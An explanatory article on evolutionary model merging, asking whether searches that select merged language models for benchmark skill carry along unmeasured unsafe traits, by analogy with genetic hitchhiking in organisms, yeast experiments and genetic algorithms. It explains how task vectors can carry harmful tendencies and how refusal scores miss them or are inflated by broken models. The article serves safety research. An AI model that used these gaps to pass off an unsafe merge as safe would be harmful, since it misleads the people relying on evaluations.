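# Evolutionary model merging and the inheritance of unsafe traits

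## What model merging is and why its safety is in question

Model merging makes a new AI model by doing arithmetic on the weights of existing ones, without further training. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds. For example, a weighted combination of the numbers from a model that is good at mathematics and one that is good at Japanese often produces a model that can do mathematics in Japanese. The new model is called a merge, and the models that went into it are its parents. Running a merge takes no more computation than running one parent. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) contrasts this with an ensemble, which runs several models side by side. Making a merge also takes little computation. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) notes that people do it on home computers, sometimes without a graphics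 card.

The hard part of merging is choosing how much of each parent to use. In evolutionary merging, a program tries many combinations, tests each one on chosen tasks and keeps the best. These tasks usually test useful skills, so they can miss a parent's other habits. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that combining models automatically, without knowing what data they were trained on, can amplify undesirable behaviour from individual parents. The warning appears in a broader impact statement and isn't backed by measurements, but the arithmetic of merging makes it plausible.

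### Task vectors and the merge formula

Most merges of language models start from fine-tuned models. A developer trains a large base model on an enormous quantity of text. Somebody else then continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as worked mathematics problems, and this second stage is fine-tuning. It moves each weight a little. The list of all those movements is the task vector:

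τ = θ_parent − θ_base

Here θ stands for a model's full list of weights, so τ holds one number per weight. The subtraction captures meaningful changes in the model's behavior. Crisostomi describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on toxic text, computed its task vector and subtracted that from the base model, which became less toxic. So a task vector can hold a harmful tendency as well as a skill, and people can add or remove either in the same way.

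To merge several parents of one base, multiply each task vector by a number and add the results to the base:

θ_merge = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

Each λ is a merging coefficient, which sets how much of one parent's task vector enters the merge. Some methods use a separate coefficient for every layer, so merging two parents with 32 layers each takes 64 coefficients instead of two.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the base had them at (1.0, 2.0). Fine-tuning on mathematics gives (1.4, 1.9), so the mathematics task vector is (0.4, −0.1). Fine-tuning on Japanese gives (0.9, 2.6), with task vector (−0.1, 0.6). With both coefficients at 0.5 the merge is

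(1.0 + 0.20 − 0.05, 2.0 − 0.05 + 0.30) = (1.15, 2.25)

which is the plain average of the two parents. Raise the mathematics coefficient to 1 and the merge becomes (1.35, 2.20). The coefficient multiplies the whole task vector. If fine-tuning made the mathematics parent better at algebra and also readier to explain how to make a poison, doubling λ doubles the weight changes behind both.

It is not obvious that a model should still work after such treatment, and models trained separately from different random starting points mostly don't survive it. Fine-tunes of one base do, because fine-tuning moves them only a short way from a common start. Song and Zheng give a bound for the simplest case, the average of two models:

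loss(θ_avg) − ½ [loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, L caps how sharply the loss can curve, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two parent models. If the parents are close together, the right-hand side is small, so the loss of the averaged model can't be much higher than the average of the parents' losses.

The inequality also applies to a smooth loss that measures harmful answers. In that case, averaging a safe parent with a nearby unsafe one gives a merged model whose loss is at most slightly worse than halfway between theirs. This is a reasonable first guess at what merging does before any selection, but it is only a guess, because a refusal is a yes-or-no event and the share of refusals can jump where a smooth loss barely changes.

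### Linear averaging, SLERP, TIES and DARE

Four methods come up again and again, and all of them are variations on the formula.

Linear averaging takes a weighted mean of the parents' weights. It is the formula above with coefficients that sum to one, so the base cancels out, as in the example.

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation) combines two models by moving from one to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that fine-tunes of a shared base have a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more with each other (1 means the same direction), and at such small angles the arc and the line nearly coincide.

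TIES is designed to stop the parents' changes from cancelling each other out. According to *Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026), the method first resets weights that fine-tuning changed only a little, then picks a direction, up or down, wherever the parents disagree, and finally merges only the changes in that direction. In the two-weight example, it would discard both changes of 0.1 and leave a combined task vector of (0.4, 0.6).

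DARE drops a random part of each parent's changes and scales up the rest to compensate. If it drops half, it doubles what is left, so the mathematics vector (0.4, −0.1) might become (0.8, 0). Over many weights the average change stays the same, which is why Bin Adil and Aamir can treat both TIES and DARE as roughly linear. People often use the two together.

TIES and DARE choose which changes in a task vector to keep by size, by sign or at random, without regard to what each change does. Because they do more than scale the whole vector, they could in principle separate a skill from an unsafe trait, but they would drop the unsafe part only by luck or because it happened to be small.

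### What an evolutionary search adds

An evolutionary search tries hundreds of merge settings, while a person merging by hand might try five or ten. Minut, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) describe the search loop in *Mergenetic*, a software library for evolutionary merging. The program starts with a population of random coefficient lists, builds the merge that each list specifies and scores every merge on a set of test questions. This score is the fitness function. The program then picks high-scoring lists, mixes and perturbs them to make new ones, and repeats the process for a fixed number of generations. Their sample script runs fifty iterations with a population of ten.

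Merging can produce large gains. Minut and colleagues combined four models, each fine-tuned for a different language, and the merged model beat each parent on a science exam in that parent's language. In Dutch, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.50 for the Dutch parent.

The user decides what goes into the fitness function. In another demonstration, they merged an English mathematics model with a Japanese one and scored each candidate on 100 mathematics problems in Japanese. A candidate that solved 40 of them got the same score whether or not it would help someone write a phishing email. The library allows several scores at once, so a user could add one for safety, and the concern is about searches where nobody adds one.

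### How common merges are

Papers on merging often state that merged models make up about 30% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models run by the hosting site Hugging Face. Minut and colleagues gave this figure in 2025, and Crisostomi repeated it in 2026. The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on 13 March 2025, with 4,576 models on it, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). The figure needs some care because it describes a closed list of models from people competing on benchmark scores, a setting that favors merging.

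Merges account for a small share of downloads, however. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had annotators label the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face week by week. Merges accounted for 3.8% of those models' downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site and found that merges were considerably rarer than other kinds of descendant.

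Both counts probably miss some merges. Longpre and colleagues labelled only models near the top of the charts, while about half the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads each, according to Hugging Face (2026). Laufer and colleagues relied on what uploaders declare, but more than 60% of the site's models document no parentage at all, according to a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues. Bin Adil and Aamir, who cite that measurement and counted 2.9 million repositories in July 2026, built a tool that can recover some of this missing history. From a small sample of a merge's weights, it estimated the parents' shares to within 0.011 of the published recipe. Companies also average different training runs of their own models before release. Crisostomi calls this practice common in industry, and no count of public uploads would catch it.

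Merging is more a practice of hobbyists and benchmark competitors than a main source of the models people download. It matters for safety mostly because it is so easy, and because the person merging often knows little about where the parent models came from.

### How researchers measure safety, and what a refusal score leaves out

In the most common test, researchers give a model a fixed list of harmful requests, such as requests for malware or for instructions to hurt someone, and count how often it declines. A second language model, the judge, usually decides whether each answer is safe. The alignment score is the share of prompts that get a safe answer, so a model that answers 30 out of 200 harmful prompts and declines the rest scores 0.85.

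*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) is unusual in listing refusal scores for merges alongside those for mathematics, code and general knowledge. Across its ten two-parent merges of five specialist models, scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, ranged only from 0.487 to 0.490, while refusal scores on HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests, ranged from 0.806 to 0.884. Some of that spread must be noise, since HarmBench has only a few hundred prompts. Still, a search with MMLU as its fitness function would have had almost no basis for selecting the merge that refused most over the one that refused least.

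Refusal scores have gaps, including one specific to merging. A bad merge can damage a model so much that it produces gibberish, which a judge will rate as harmless, so the alignment score rises because the model is broken. A refusal score therefore means little without a capability score and, preferably, a count of how often the model refuses innocent questions.

The other, wider gap is that refusal is only one behaviour among many. A model can refuse every time to explain how to build a bomb and still give dangerous medical advice in response to an ordinary question, or put a security hole in code it was asked to write. Researchers look for such behaviour by asking open-ended questions that contain no harmful request, such as "what would you do if you ruled the world?", and having a judge rate how hostile, deceptive or reckless the answers are. They need these tests most for detecting emergent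 misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. However, the results depend on which judge the researchers use, how they word its instructions and where they draw the line between odd and misaligned. Researchers also cannot learn much from either kind of test about how a model behaves as an agent over many steps.

### The question

A parent model may have both a useful skill and an unsafe trait, meaning a measurable harmful tendency that the fitness function does not measure. If a search selects merges only for the skill, does that selection raise the unsafe trait above its level in merges made without selection?

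The last clause matters most. A merge with an unsafe parent will often be less safe than the base model, search or no search, simply because some of that parent's task vector is in it. To isolate the effect of selection, compare the merges that the search keeps with merges of the same parents, made by the same method, with coefficients drawn the way the search draws them before it has scored anything:

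effect of selection = (unsafe rate of the merges kept) − (average unsafe rate of the unselected merges)

The unsafe rate is one minus the alignment score. A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Suppose the mathematics parent is the unsafe one, the base model answers 2% of harmful prompts, and the search draws four candidates.

| Coefficient of the mathematics parent | Mathematics score | Harmful prompts answered |
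|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 51 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 58 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 55 | 22% |

The search keeps the third candidate, which answers 14% of harmful prompts, 12 points more than the base model. The four candidates average 12%, so merging accounts for 10 points of the increase and selection for the other 2. If the mathematics score had peaked at a coefficient of 0.4, the search would have kept a merge that answers 8%, and selection would have made the result safer than a random pick.

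Geneticists call a positive effect of this kind hitchhiking, in which a trait that selection does not favour spreads because it is inherited together with one that selection does favour. Whether this happens in merging depends on how closely the skill and the unsafe trait are linked in the parent's weights, and on whether the search can take one without the other. A merge can also be less safe than any of its parents because their changes interfere with each other. Hitchhiking does not explain that case, since there was no unsafe trait to inherit.

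## How genes hitchhike, in organisms and in genetic algorithms

Genes hitchhike because parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches that each carry many genes. When selection makes one variant more common, neighbouring variants on the same stretch become more common too. How far this effect reaches depends on how often reproduction breaks up the stretches.

### Linkage and linkage disequilibrium

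Chromosomes can carry different variants at the same place in the genome, say A or a at one place and B or b at another. When an organism with two copies of each chromosome makes eggs or sperm, the copies swap segments in a process called recombination, so a chromosome can end up with A from one copy and B from the other. The recombination rate r is the chance, per generation, that recombination separates two given places. It is 0.5 for places on different chromosomes and can be less than one in a million for close neighbours. Two places are linked if r is below 0.5.

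Linkage disequilibrium is a different thing, despite the name. It is a statistical association between variants in a population:

D = p_AB − p_A p_B

Here p_AB is the share of chromosomes that carry both A and B, p_A is the share that carry A, and p_B is the share that carry B. If 30% carry A and 40% carry B, then 12% would carry both if the two were independent. If 20% carry both, D is 0.20 − 0.12 = 0.08. Closely linked variants can have a D of zero if recombination has had enough time to shuffle them. Variants on different chromosomes can be temporarily associated, for example just after two populations with different variants have mixed.

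Recombination wears D down at a steady rate. In each generation, a fraction 1 − r of chromosomes come through with the two places still together, so A and B occur together on them as often as before. The other fraction, r, take their two variants from different parental chromosomes, and if mating is random, A and B meet there only by chance. So the new p_AB is (1 − r)p_AB + r p_A p_B. Subtract p_A p_B and what is left is (1 − r)D, which means that after t generations

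D_t = D_0 (1 − r)^t

With r = 0.01, 37% of the association remains after 100 generations. With r = 0.5, only 0.1% remains after 10.

A new mutation always starts out in linkage disequilibrium because it appears on a single chromosome, so its first copies all have the same neighbouring variants. Recombination gradually separates the mutation from these neighbours. If the mutation is useful and spreads faster than recombination separates them, the neighbours spread with it, which is called hitchhiking.

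### How far a selective sweep reaches

Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated the size of the effect while trying to explain a puzzle about enzymes. Species with huge populations have about as much variety in their enzymes as species with small ones, although chance removes neutral variants (those that neither help nor harm) much more slowly from a large population. This might be explained if each favourable mutation wiped out the variety around it as it spread. Biologists now call this spread and the accompanying loss of variety a selective sweep. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, traces the word "hitch-hiking" to a 1967 model by Kojima and Schaffer in which selection favoured both of the linked mutations.

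In the simplest version of the 1974 model, each organism has one copy of each chromosome. A favourable mutation B appears once, on a chromosome that carries allele a. Organisms with B leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the others leave, and having A or a does not affect survival. Let p be the share of chromosomes with B, Q the share of A among chromosomes with B, and R the share of A among chromosomes without B.

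At the start Q is zero, because the only B chromosome carries a. Without recombination Q would stay at zero, and A would vanish when B took over. Recombination lets A leak in:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

dQ/dt = r(1 − p)(R − Q)

The second equation holds because a B chromosome can pick up A only by recombining (rate r) with a chromosome that lacks B (share 1 − p). The gap R − Q starts at R₀, A's original frequency, and shrinks as e^(−rt). If r is so small that the gap barely changes during the sweep, dividing the second equation by the first gives dQ/dp = rR₀/(sp). Integrating from one copy in a population of N up to the whole population gives

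Q_final / R₀ ≈ (r/s) ln N

The left side is the fraction of A's original frequency that remains. The right side is easier to remember as a waiting time, because B takes roughly (ln N)/s generations to become common, and in each generation recombination has a chance r of giving a B chromosome a different neighbour.

The approximation is good when A keeps less than about a tenth of its frequency, and too high beyond that. The exact results for a population of one million, which Maynard Smith and Haigh also calculated, are these:

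| r/s | A keeps, if B is worth 1% | A keeps, if B is worth 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.005 | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 0.01 | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.02 | 24.2% | 25.1% |
| 0.05 | 49.8% | 51.3% |

The two columns almost match, although selection is ten times stronger in the second, because hitchhiking depends on the ratio of recombination (r) to selection (s). A mutation with ten times the advantage carries along a stretch of chromosome about ten times as long. Charlesworth writes that r/s has to be substantially less than 1 for there to be much effect.

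Hitchhiking also depends on dominance. In organisms with two copies of each chromosome, a mutation with a 10% fitness benefit that starts at a frequency of one in a million cuts A to a tenth of its frequency if r is at most 0.00036, provided a single copy of the mutation already helps. If the benefit is recessive, so that only organisms with two copies get it, r has to be below about one in a hundred million. Few organisms carry two copies of a rare recessive mutation, so it stays rare for a very long time and recombination has plenty of time to change the alleles near it.

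In these equations A becomes rare but never quite disappears. Maynard Smith and Haigh therefore asked separately how likely a sweep is to eliminate A altogether, in the case where weaker selection would otherwise keep both A and a in the population. The probability is roughly e^(−Nr), and s drops out. Stronger selection leaves less time for a chromosome with both A and B to appear, but it also makes such a chromosome more likely to survive once it has appeared, and the two effects cancel. They checked a version of the formula by simulating populations of 200. With s = 0.1 and r = 0.01, B took over in 17 of 87 runs, and A vanished in 7 of those 17, against a prediction of 7.45. With r = 0.05, B took over 13 times and A survived every time. (In the other 70 of the 87 runs B itself died out, which is the usual fate of a new mutation, even a good one.)

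They estimated that a ten-thousandfold increase in population size makes a neutral variant last ten thousand times longer if only chance removes it, but about four times longer if sweeps do. The second figure depends on how much selection there is, and in a reply to critics, *The hitch-hiking effect*, they conceded that their conclusion would be wrong if there were typically much less than they had assumed. Charlesworth thinks sweeps are unlikely to explain the enzyme data. The model of a single sweep has held up much better, and later work builds on it.

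### Harmful passengers

So far the passenger has been neutral. Now suppose that B gives a 5% benefit and that the chromosome it arises on also carries a variant with a 2% cost. If the two effects multiply, organisms with both leave

1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029

offspring for every one that the others leave. The pair spreads as if it were a single mutation worth 2.9%, and the harmful variant becomes common although selection is working against it the whole time.

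The harmful variant slows the sweep. In a population of a million with one copy of each chromosome, the pair needs about 970 generations to go from one copy to all but one, while B alone would need about 570. The extra time gives recombination more chances to produce a chromosome that has B but not the harmful variant. Such a chromosome has a 2% advantage over the pair. If r is 0.001, the sweep produces about 35,000 of these chromosomes. Most of their lineages die out by chance, but some will almost certainly survive and eventually replace the pair. If r is one in ten million, the sweep produces only three or four, and the harmful variant will probably end up in every member of the population. After that, recombination can't remove it, because there is no healthy copy left to recombine with.

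A passenger that is too harmful can't hitchhike. If it reduces the number of offspring by 6% instead of 2%, the product is 0.987 and the pair dies out. This is why textbooks such as LibreTexts' *The Effects of Linked Selection* say that variants hitchhike if they are neutral or not too deleterious. But "deleterious" here means that the variant reduces the number of offspring. A trait that is harmful only in other ways is neutral under selection, so this limit doesn't apply to it. The same is true of an unsafe trait in a merge search that never scores it.

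### Background selection and Hill–Robertson interference

Linkage can also destroy useful or harmless variety. Charlesworth, Morgan and Charlesworth (1993), in *The Effect of Deleterious Mutations on Neutral Molecular Variation*, described a process they called background selection. Harmful mutations arise all the time and selection keeps removing them. A neutral variant that sits on the same chromosome as one of them disappears with it, unless recombination moves it to a better chromosome first. In fruit flies a typical harmful mutation lasts only about 50 generations, so without recombination the only neutral variants with a long-term future are those on chromosomes free of harmful mutations. The share of such chromosomes is

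f₀ = exp(−U / 2hs)

U is the average number of new harmful mutations per individual per generation in the part of the genome under study. The letter s now stands for the reduction in fitness from two copies of a harmful mutation, and h for the fraction of that reduction that one copy causes. With U = 0.01 and hs = 0.02, the exponent is −0.25 and f₀ is 0.78, so background selection removes 22% of the neutral diversity. With U = 0.1 and the same hs, f₀ falls to 0.08, so background selection removes 92%.

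Charlesworth and colleagues tested the formula by simulating 1,024 genes subject to harmful mutation, with U = 0.01 and no recombination. A population of 3,200 kept 73% of the diversity expected without background selection. The formula predicts 78%, a difference about as large as the sampling error. When they added recombination, the effect shrank quickly.

Background selection makes sweeps harder to detect because both can reduce variety in stretches of the genome with little recombination. Such stretches of the fruit fly genome have unusually little variety, which biologists at first took as a sign of past sweeps, but in 2008 Charlesworth wrote that nobody had yet ruled out background selection as a major cause. A loss of variety next to a favourable gene is therefore weak evidence of hitchhiking by itself. Following individual variants as they spread gives stronger evidence.

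Beneficial mutations also interfere with each other. William Hill and Alan Robertson described the problem in 1966, and geneticists call it Hill–Robertson interference. Suppose one chromosome acquires a mutation that raises fitness by 5%, and another acquires one at a different place that raises it by 3%. Without recombination the two compete, and the 3% mutation dies out even though it is better than the version most of the population carries. It can survive only if it arises again on a chromosome that already carries the other. With recombination, some offspring inherit both and have an advantage of about 8%.

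How much a population loses this way depends on how many sweeps are happening at once. *The reduction in fixation probability caused by substitutions at linked loci* reports that, without recombination and with frequent enough sweeps, a favourable mutation is about as likely to take over as a neutral one. *Effect of background selection against deleterious mutations on weakly selected linked variants* reports that background selection also makes advantageous mutations less likely to take over, and makes slightly harmful ones more likely to. In both cases selection acts on whole chromosomes, so the fate of each variant depends partly on its neighbours.

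### Pleiotropy and epistasis

In pleiotropy, one variant has two effects. It can look just like hitchhiking, because a bad trait spreads along with a good one, but recombination can't separate the two traits.

The sickle-cell variant of the haemoglobin gene shows the difference. People with one copy have some protection against malaria, and people with two copies have sickle-cell disease. Both effects come from the same change in the same gene, so recombination cannot separate them. As malaria made the variant more common, some of the surrounding DNA hitchhiked with it. Charlesworth cites the resulting association as an early example of a partial sweep observed in DNA. Over enough generations, recombination will separate the variant from that surrounding DNA.

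Researchers can tell linkage from pleiotropy by breeding many offspring and looking for any that have one trait without the other. If they find some, the traits have separate causes. If none of 1,000 offspring show the traits apart, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that the recombination rate r is below about 0.003, so the causes could still be separate but very close together. The distinction may not matter much during a fast sweep, since recombination would hardly ever separate such a close pair before the sweep ends.

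Another complication is epistasis, where the effect of one variant depends on which others are present. The 1.05 × 0.98 calculation assumed there was none. Two variants that are harmless in their own lineages can be harmful in combination, making offspring less fit than either parent. Recombination causes this problem by bringing together variants that selection has never tested together.

### The test in yeast

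If this theory is right, harmful mutations should hitchhike in an asexual population but not spread far in an otherwise identical sexual one. McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016) made this comparison in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, using baker's yeast, which can reproduce either way.

They kept 6 sexual and 12 asexual populations for about 1,000 generations, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells. All of them grew by cell division most of the time, but every 90 generations the researchers made the sexual populations mate, for a total of 11 rounds. Yeast does not mate reliably on command, so the researchers gave the cells drug-resistance and nutrient genes that made it possible to kill any cell that had skipped a step. Fewer than 0.1% slipped through. For two mutations on different chromosomes, where r is 0.5, 11 rounds of mating are enough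 to reduce an association to 0.05% of its starting value.

McDonald and colleagues also checked several ways that sex could have made a difference apart from recombination. The sexual populations were starved to make them form spores, but this did not change the mutation rate, and neither group had adapted to starvation better than the other. Each sexual population also consisted of two subpopulations, one per mating type, which might have increased its effective size. To test this, the researchers split extra asexual populations in two and mixed the halves every 90 generations. These populations adapted no faster than unmixed ones.

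The sexual populations adapted significantly faster. To find out why, the researchers sequenced four populations of each kind every 90 generations and followed the mutations, an average of 44 per population. In the asexual populations, groups of unrelated mutations rose and fell in frequency together. Mutations that change a protein were about as likely to take over as those that don't, which suggests that selection had little effect on which kind took over. In the sexual populations, mutations rose and fell largely independently. Fewer took over, and the great majority of those changed a protein.

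These patterns fit hitchhiking, but they don't show that any particular hitchhiking mutation was harmful. To test this, the researchers crossed an evolved cell from each sequenced population with the original strain, so that each mutation ended up in offspring with many different combinations of the others. They grew this mixture for 70 generations and sequenced it four times. If a mutation became rarer on average across those combinations, it was harmful in its own right. They also rebuilt mutations in four genes one at a time and measured their effects directly.

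Every group of mutations that took over an asexual population contained at least one beneficial mutation, and significantly harmful mutations took over alongside beneficial ones. In the sexual populations, researchers found no harmful mutation that had taken over. Some harmful mutations hitchhiked to a moderate frequency, then stalled or disappeared.

The one apparent exception was a mutation in a gene called MET2. It spread throughout a sexual population, although it was clearly harmful when the researchers put it into the original strain. When they tested it in an evolved cell from that population, it was beneficial. This is epistasis strong enough to make a harmful mutation beneficial, and McDonald and colleagues acknowledge that other mutations on their list might behave the same way.

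The finding that nothing harmful took over in the sexual lines is based on four populations. Sequencing detected only small changes in DNA, and only those that reached a frequency of about 10%. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the cells used to measure individual effects came from generation 990 in the asexual populations and generation 630 in the sexual ones, so the sexual lines had less time to accumulate harmful mutations. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence that recombination removes harmful passengers, because the researchers controlled recombination and tracked the passengers directly, and the contrast was large.

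### Hitchhiking in genetic algorithms

Hitchhiking can also happen in genetic algorithms. These are related to the evolutionary searches people use to merge models, but their candidates are usually strings of ones and zeros. Strings that score higher get more copies in the next generation. The program then mutates the copies by flipping a few bits, and recombines them by cutting two strings at the same point and swapping the ends (crossover).

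Many researchers believed that crossover made genetic algorithms powerful because it could join a good piece of one string to a good piece of another. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, designed a problem that should have been ideal for crossover. Each 64-bit string was divided into eight blocks of eight bits. A block earned 8 points if all its bits were ones and nothing otherwise. Larger complete pieces earned bonuses of 16 points for each of four neighbouring pairs of blocks, 32 for each half of the string and 64 for the whole. A string of 64 ones scored the maximum of 256.

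They ran the program 50 times with a population of 128. As expected, it found the best string faster with crossover, taking an average of 590 generations instead of 1,022. A hill climber, which improves a string by small changes, never found the best string in the equivalent of 2,000 generations.

Then they removed the bonuses for pairs and halves. They expected this to slow the search, since those bonuses were supposed to be stepping stones. Instead the average fell by 163 generations, to 427. With 50 runs of each version, that difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

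Mitchell and colleagues settled on hitchhiking as the explanation. Suppose one string has completed its first two blocks. With the bonuses it scores 8 + 8 + 16 = 32, while a string that has completed only the last block scores 8. The first string's descendants take over the population within a few generations, and they carry the rest of that string with them, including many zeros in places where other strings already had complete blocks. The program then has to discover those blocks again. Without the bonuses, the first string scores only 16, its descendants spread more slowly, and crossover has time to combine the two strings' blocks. Mitchell and colleagues saw this when they plotted how common each block was over time. When a pair of blocks took over, the share of strings with one of the other blocks dropped, sometimes to zero.

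The sweep formula gives a rough idea of which bits should hitchhike most. Crossover happened with probability 0.7 and cut the string at one of 63 points, so it separated neighbouring bits with probability 0.7/63, or about 0.011, and bits 48 places apart with probability 0.53. The program limited the best strings to an average of 1.5 offspring, so s was at most 0.5. With s at 0.5, r/s is about 0.02 for neighbours and about 1 for the distant pair. Bits next to a successful block should therefore hitchhike easily, and bits at the far end of the string should mostly escape. Mitchell and Forrest report in *Fitness Landscapes*, a later handbook entry, that hitchhiking particularly held back the positions close to a successful block. But in the 1992 runs, zeros also hitchhiked in the opposite half of the string, further away than the formula would suggest. The formula assumes a large population,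 and in a population of 128 a sweep can be over in about ten generations, so chance has a large effect.

Stephanie Forrest and Melanie Mitchell returned to the problem in 1993, using a version called R1 that has no bonuses for pairs or halves. This time they included a simpler kind of hill climber, which keeps a single string, flips one bit at random and accepts the result unless the score goes down. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest later reported that the genetic algorithm needed an average of 61,334 evaluations to find the best string, about ten times the hill climber's 6,179, even though the problem was designed to suit the genetic algorithm. They again blamed hitchhiking. Hitchhiking can't affect the hill climber, because it has no population for a successful string to take over and it rejects any change that breaks a finished block.

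Researchers disagree about how much of the gap hitchhiking explains. Howard and Sheppard (2004), in *The Royal Road Not Taken*, note that many studies have found the same poor performance and that researchers have offered several explanations for it. The plots from 1992 are good evidence that hitchhiking happened, but they don't show that it accounts for all of the tenfold difference, since a genetic algorithm and a hill climber differ in other ways.

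The hitchhikers in these experiments were easy to notice because every zero prevented a higher score. The program slowed down when zeros spread and eventually had to get rid of them. If the fitness function had ignored some of the 64 positions, zeros could have spread there just as easily, and no one could have detected them from the scores or the running time.

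## How merge searches propose, combine and select models

Published merge searches almost always score models on benchmark skill, but they vary widely in how finely they mix weights. Finer mixing gives a search more ways to take a skill from a parent model without some of that parent's other behaviour. For example, a search that uses a separate coefficient for each layer can take the early layers mostly from one parent and the late layers mostly from another.

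### CMA-ES and the first merge search

*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach that later work builds on. The researchers, at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. The parent models were one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. A merged model's fitness was the share of 1,069 school mathematics problems, translated into Japanese, that it answered with the correct final number and reasoning in Japanese.

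They merged with DARE and TIES together, which takes two numbers per parent, a merging coefficient and a density. The density is the share of the parent's weight changes that remains after DARE's random dropping. Three parents therefore need six numbers.

To choose them, the program used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard way to search over lists of numbers when there is no gradient to follow. CMA-ES doesn't breed candidates in pairs. It keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over lists and draws every candidate x from it:

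x = m + σ · N(0, C)

Here m is the centre of the distribution, σ is the overall step size, and N(0, C) is random noise. The matrix C records which numbers tend to rise and fall together. After scoring a batch of merges, the program moves m to a weighted average of the best lists and stretches C in the directions in which those lists differed from the old centre. It also increases σ when successive moves point the same way and reduces it when they cancel out. If merges do well only when the mathematics and Japanese coefficients are both high, the best lists will have high values for both. The program adjusts C to reflect this pattern, so the two coefficients tend to vary together in later generations.

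Akiba and colleagues started all six numbers at 0.5, with σ at 1/6, and set the population size to 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, where n is how many numbers the search tunes. For six numbers that is nine merges per generation, so their 1,000 trials came to about 111 generations. They kept the merge with the best training score and tested it on 250 other problems. (Draws from the starting distribution, before any scoring, would be the right unselected merges for measuring hitchhiking in this search.)

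| Model | Mathematics in Japanese | Average of nine Japanese tests |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics parent, WizardMath | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Mathematics parent, Abel | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES merge, standard settings | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| DARE-TIES merge, searched settings | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Searched layer order | 36.4 | 53.2 |
| Both searches combined | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The merge in the table has one coefficient and one density per parent, although later papers often cite this work for layer-by-layer merging. Akiba and colleagues also tried different settings for different groups of layers but saw no notable improvement, which they attributed to having too little data. Separate settings for each of Mistral's 32 layers and its input and output embeddings would have meant tuning about 200 numbers instead of six.

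The three final coefficients were similar, and their sum approached 2. They started at 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total, so the search increased the parents' combined contribution by as much as a third. If an unsafe trait grows with the coefficient, as the merge formula suggests, selecting for mathematics would have strengthened any such trait inherited from these parents. The paper has no measurement that could confirm this.

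The table does allow a rough comparison for abilities that the search mostly didn't score. On the nine Japanese tests, the searched merge averaged 4 points more than a merge of the same parents with standard settings. One of the nine tests is mathematics, which probably explains part of the gain, and a single standard recipe is a weaker baseline than many random ones would be. Still, selecting for one skill seems to have improved others. Compared with the Japanese parent, the searched merge rose from 73.9 to 89.5 in reading comprehension but fell from 72.1 to 65.7 in logical inference.

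Another of their experiments added irrelevant parents, such as a French model and a biomedical one. With eight of them, the mathematics score fell from 50.0 to 40.8. The drop is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. A perfect search would have avoided it by setting the irrelevant parents' coefficients to zero. The result suggests that even material that lowers the score can stay in a merge because the search fails to remove it.

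Akiba and colleagues write that their study "does not encompass instruction fine-tuning or alignment" and that merges inherit their parents' limitations. Some of their merges gave incoherent answers. They did not test how the merges respond to harmful requests.

### Searching over the order of layers

Their second kind of search changes which layers the text passes through, without changing the weights. For two parents with 32 layers each, they arranged three copies of the full set of 64 layers in sequence and gave each of the 192 positions a switch that includes or skips that layer. CMA-ES tuned the switches and a set of scaling factors, which adjust the signal when a layer receives input from a layer it didn't originally follow. This search ran for 100 generations with a population of 128.

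Used alone, it beat the better mathematics parent by 6 points, but its average on the nine Japanese tests was lower than any parent's. Layers that work well in their own models can work badly together, which is closer to epistasis than to hitchhiking. When Akiba and colleagues started from the DARE-TIES merge and the Japanese parent, the mathematics score rose by another 3 points and the nine-test average fell by 4. The search selected models only on their mathematics scores, so the lower average did not count against this one.

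### M2N2: an archive of models with shared rewards

*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), also from Sakana AI, returned to a method more like breeding. The method, M2N2 (Model Merging of Natural Niches), keeps an archive of whole models, which at first contains only the original parents. At each step, the program merges two models from the archive and scores the result. If the new model scores higher than the worst one in the archive, it replaces that model and can become a parent itself.

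To merge models A and B, the program draws a mixing ratio w and a split point at random:

θ_new = concat( f(A₁, B₁; w), f(A₂, B₂; 1 − w) )

A₁ and B₁ are the parents' weights before the split point, and A₂ and B₂ are the weights after it. The function f mixes them by SLERP, and concat joins the two parts. If w is B's share before the split, w = 0.2 gives a model that is 80% A before the split and 80% B after it. At w = 0, the formula becomes ordinary crossover. The split can fall anywhere, including inside a layer, and each merge can add one more boundary, so later generations can mix the parents' weights in smaller sections.

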